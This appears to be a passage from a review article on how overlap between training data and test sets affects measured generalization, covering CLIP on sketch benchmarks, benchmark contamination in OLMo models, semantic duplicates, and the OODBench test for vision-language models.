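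| Test set used for the deletions | Pictures deleted | Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch | Accuracy on ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50.2% | 72.9% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 44.8% | 69.4% |
| ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 46.9% | 69.5% |
| Six test sets together | 12.4 million | 44.1% | 67.9% |

A network trained on ImageNet with the same ordinary accuracy as CLIP would score about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch, according to the trend used to calculate effective robustness. CLIP still scored 44.8%, so Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that close matches explain only a small part of its advantage.

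### Removing a whole style

The deletions left many drawings in the training set. For a test sketch of a dog, they removed similar sketches of dogs but left most sketches of cats and chairs. CLIP could still learn what sketches look like in general and combine this with what it learned about dogs from photographs.

A follow-up, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), removed the style itself. The researchers labelled 19,000 LAION pictures by hand as natural images, renditions (such as drawings and paintings) or ambiguous, and trained classifiers to sort the rest. At a strict setting, the classifiers identified 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. At least 6.4% of the pictures left after the earlier deletions, or more than 11 million, were renditions, compared with 7.9% before.

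They then trained CLIP from scratch on different sets of 57 million pictures. The table shows average accuracy on several test sets of each style, with pictures in the wrong style removed.

| Training pictures | Natural test images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

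Replacing 13 million natural training images with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and barely changed it on natural images. The test pictures were the same each time, so their difficulty can't explain the difference. This is much stronger evidence of a failure on unfamiliar data than a low score on a hard test set. If anything, the experiment understates the effect, because in a check on labelled data, about 5% of the pictures the classifier accepted as natural were not.

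The two experiments removed different kinds of images from CLIP's training data, which is why their results on whether it generalizes seem to conflict. To handle the test sketches, CLIP needs some kind of drawings in its training data, but not near-copies of those sketches. The scores of 44.8% and 17.8% aren't directly comparable, since the second is an average over seven test sets. Still, the follow-up clearly weakens the earlier suggestion that CLIP's robustness to sketches comes mainly from general features.

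Drawings in the training data don't explain all of web data's advantage. On shifted tests made of photographs, such as ImageNetV2, CLIP trained only on natural images had about the same effective robustness as CLIP trained on ordinary LAION data. LAION's photographs may include the unusual angles and backgrounds in those tests, or their variety may help in some other way. To find out, researchers would have to remove every photograph taken from an unusual angle, but unusual angles are harder to define than drawings. Even sketches are hard to separate from photographs, according to the 2023 study, because a photograph can contain a tattoo or a small drawing on an object.

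### Test questions in pretraining text

Language models raise the same problem. The training data for the OLMo family of models is public, so researchers can search it for test questions. The paper *Gaperon* (2025) found 24% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used test of academic knowledge, word for word in OLMo-2's training data. For OLMo-1, the figure was 1%.

OLMo-2's 7-billion-parameter model scored 6.2 points higher on the questions found in its training data than on the rest. The other nine models in the comparison also scored 3.8 to 8.5 points higher on those questions. Those models may have been trained on the same web pages, or the questions that circulate online may be easier. *Gaperon* does not rule out either explanation.

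Comparing the sizes of these gains across models can help estimate the effect of overlap. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most plausible continuation of a text. Some of its passages come from the website WikiHow, and 19% of those appeared in OLMo-2's training data with the correct ending. A small OLMo-2 model scored 4.3 points higher on these matched passages than on the WikiHow passages overall, while seven other models scored 0.5 to 2.6 points higher. The matched passages therefore seem slightly easier for all the models, and overlap may have given OLMo-2 another two to four points. This estimate would be too low if the other models had also trained on those pages.

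Training data can match a test without containing its questions. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) measures the match with the cross-entropy of word frequencies:

H = −Σ q(w) log₂ p(w)

Here q(w) is the frequency of word w in the test and p(w) is its frequency in the training text. H is lower when words common in the test are also common in training. A model trained on 60 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, scored 73.7% on easy school science questions, and H was 11.2 bits. A model of the same size trained on as much text from another collection, DCLM, scored 70.2%, and H was 11.5 bits. Both collections contained 99.99% of the test's vocabulary, so a check for unseen words would not have revealed the difference. But educational pages also explain more science, so word frequencies may not be the cause of the higher score.

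*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) changes the training data instead of only measuring correlations. The method ranks web documents by their similarity to benchmark questions and trains models on the top 10% of the text. These models improve on the target tasks, which shows that a benchmark score partly reflects how well the training data matches the benchmark, even when nobody copies the questions.

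### Duplicates in different words

Searches for exact text miss reworded questions. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for semantic duplicates, which are training examples that teach a model how to solve a test problem but are worded differently. They searched a 1% sample of OLMo 3's pretraining data and all of its later training data. For each test problem, they retrieved the most similar texts and had another language model judge whether these were duplicates.

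They found duplicates for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems in a set from the programming contest site CodeForces. No standard method for removing test questions from training data caught more than 6.5% of these duplicates. The MBPP exercises are basic, so finding duplicates for all of them is less alarming than it sounds. One asks for a function that flattens a nested list, which any large collection of code will contain.

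On CodeForces, easier problems were more likely to have duplicates. A test of the hardest problems would therefore contain more problems that are new to the model, so its score would reflect both difficulty and unfamiliarity.

Spiesberger and colleagues also tested whether duplicates raise scores. They split 250 murder mysteries from MuSR in half and fine-tuned OLMo 3 on rewritten versions of one half. Accuracy rose from 66% to about 86% on both halves, including the one with no duplicates in the training data. Fine-tuning on the texts most similar to the mysteries, none of which were duplicates, changed accuracy by less than 3 points. The rewritten mysteries came with solutions by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, so part of the gain may come from learning its way of reasoning.

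In a more realistic experiment, duplicates made up 500 of 10,000 training examples. For OLMo 3 and two Qwen models, accuracy on the other half of the mysteries was 10 to 11 points higher than after training without duplicates. But training on rewritten logic puzzles from ZebraLogic barely helped with other puzzles.

These gains are a problem for studies that compare "seen" and "unseen" questions from one benchmark. If training on duplicates of some questions helps the model answer all of them, the two groups will have similar scores, and the comparison will underestimate the effect of overlap.

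### Overlap doesn't explain everything

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, give an example where overlap was the wrong explanation. They deleted all the nouns from MNLI and ANLI, the two sets of sentence pairs, and measured how much of their above-chance accuracy models kept:

R = 100% × (accuracy without nouns − chance) / (original accuracy − chance)

Chance is 33.3%, so a model whose accuracy falls from 90% to 70% has an R of 65%. Models that answered without reasoning first had an R of 36% to 72% on MNLI but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. OLMo's public data contained the first text of 21% of the pairs in MNLI, compared with 72% in ANLI's first round. This is evidence against memorisation as the reason for the higher R on MNLI, even though MNLI is the older dataset.

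Talman and Chatzikyriakidis then compared the pairs whose first text was in the training data with the rest. The difference was statistically significant in only 7 of 80 comparisons, with effects in both directions. Chance alone would produce about four such results. The search covered only exact matches, so it could have missed rewritten copies, and it used the data of an earlier OLMo version.

The best evidence comes from 368 new pairs based on Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Some imitate MNLI's style, and others avoid words that hint at the label, such as "not" in contradictions. When the nouns were removed, all eight language models kept more of their accuracy on the MNLI-style pairs than on the others. No model could have memorised these pairs, so shortcuts in the wording are a better explanation than overlap with training data. Memorisation may still contribute to scores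 on MNLI itself for models with undisclosed training data.

### Guessing what a model hasn't seen

When a model's training data are secret, researchers need a substitute for them, and *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) uses web search. Questions from the general licensing exam had much closer matches online than questions from the specialist exams, with a median edit distance of 0.52 compared with 0.77 (0 means the texts are identical and 1 means they are entirely different). But a page can be online without being in a model's training data. The specialist exams are probably also harder, so researchers couldn't tell whether a lower score on them was due to the difficulty or to the weaker online matches.

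Other researchers infer exposure from a model's behaviour. This is also unreliable, because models sometimes get leaked questions wrong, as *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation* (2025) found.

*OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses behaviour to choose the test examples themselves. It is for vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, and contains about 40,000 pairs of a picture and an object in it. The pictures come from collections of everyday photographs and street scenes. Lin and colleagues selected the pairs as follows:

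1. Two models, CLIP and BLIP-2, score how well the name of each object matches the picture.
2. A model flags the pair if the score is below 0.05 or if another category scores higher than the correct one.
3. Pairs flagged by only one model form the simpler test, and pairs flagged by both form the harder one.
4. People check a sample of the results.

The tested models then answer whether the object is in the picture, and whether it is absent. Guessing gives 50%.

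| Model | Ordinary pairs | Flagged by one model | Flagged by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.0% | 73.4% | 65.1% |
| Gemini | 91.1% | 71.8% | 63.5% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 91.7% | 72.4% | 58.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 84.8% | 64.5% | 63.2% |

All ten models scored 22 to 33 points lower on the pairs flagged by both than on the ordinary pairs. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may do better.

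### Does selection by behaviour measure unfamiliarity?

Lin and colleagues justify their selection with information theory. An ideally trained matching model gives a picture x and a description c the score:

f(x, c) = τ log(p(c|x) / p(c)) + b(x)

Here p(c) is how often the description occurs overall, p(c|x) is how likely it is for this picture, τ is a constant, and b(x) depends only on the picture. If "spoon" applies to 1% of pictures overall and 50% of pictures like this one, the ratio p(c|x)/p(c) is 50. If it applies to 2% of pictures like this one, the ratio is 2 and the score is much lower. Lin and colleagues treat a low score as a sign that models learned too little about such cases in training.

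But the score can also be low because the spoon is tiny or half hidden, or because people rarely mention spoons when they caption pictures of kitchens. Kitchens with half-hidden spoons are common in photographs, so a model may have trained on thousands of them and still have trouble detecting the spoon. Lin and colleagues' definition of out-of-distribution data includes objects that are incidental to the scene. By that definition, an example can count as out of distribution even if the training set is full of similar ones.

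On ImageNet-Sketch, CLIP's accuracy is 35% for sketches with no close match in its training data and 69% for sketches with a duplicate there. In a test with 1,000 sketches of each kind, CLIP would get 650 of the first group and 310 of the second wrong. If researchers kept only these errors as a test of unfamiliar images, about a third of the test would be sketches with a duplicate in the training data. They would also leave out the 350 unfamiliar sketches that CLIP got right, which are the best evidence that it can generalize.

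Lin and colleagues offer separate evidence for models with known training data. They estimate how much of a similarly selected set of examples overlaps in meaning with each model's training data, and report negligible overlap for 49 of 50 models. This evidence is relevant, but the estimate depends on what counts as a match. The photographs also come from familiar sources, including COCO, which they mention among the datasets often used to train such models.

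For closed models, whose training data is secret, *OODBench* uses the drop in accuracy itself as evidence. It tests whether accuracy is lower on the flagged pairs and whether the drop is about as large as for the open models. This argument is circular, because any sufficiently hard test would meet both conditions, even one whose examples are as familiar as those of a random test. *OODBench* is therefore a difficulty-based test for closed models. It may contain many unfamiliar examples, but we can't tell how many from the scores.

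This method avoids one weakness of adversarial filtering, which is that the selected examples may be hard mainly for the models used to select them. When Lin and colleagues replaced CLIP and BLIP-2 with two other matching models, the accuracy of four tested models on the flagged COCO pictures changed by at most 2.2 points. Models that use CLIP to process images had no obvious disadvantage either, since the two in the comparison lost 22 and 24 points and the other eight lost 22 to 33. The flagged pairs therefore seem to be hard for vision-language models in general.

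### What hard tests can still show

A hard test can reveal a weakness without explaining it. GPT-4o correctly answered 96% of the questions whose answer was "yes" on ordinary pairs, compared with 71% on the pairs flagged by both models. If the missed object is a pedestrian, the weakness matters to the developer of a self-driving car whether or not the training data included similar scenes. The developer would still need to know the cause to choose a remedy. More training pictures may help if the scene is unfamiliar, but may do little if the pedestrian is barely visible.

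Comparisons between models are harder to interpret. If one model scores 80% on a hard test and another scores 70%, the first may generalize better, or it may have trained on more of the questions. Difficulty rankings based on thousands of models have the same problem, because a question can look easy when many of those models have already seen it. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend also reporting results on a second benchmark from the same field. A gain on only one benchmark suggests that the model has learned that benchmark's particular questions. However, this check requires the model to score well above chance on the second benchmark, and their own comparison for the murder mysteries did not meet this condition.

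Newly written questions avoid exact copies, but they may still resemble the training data. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's new sentence pairs used a familiar task and style of writing, and all eight language models scored between 93% and 100% on them before the nouns were removed.
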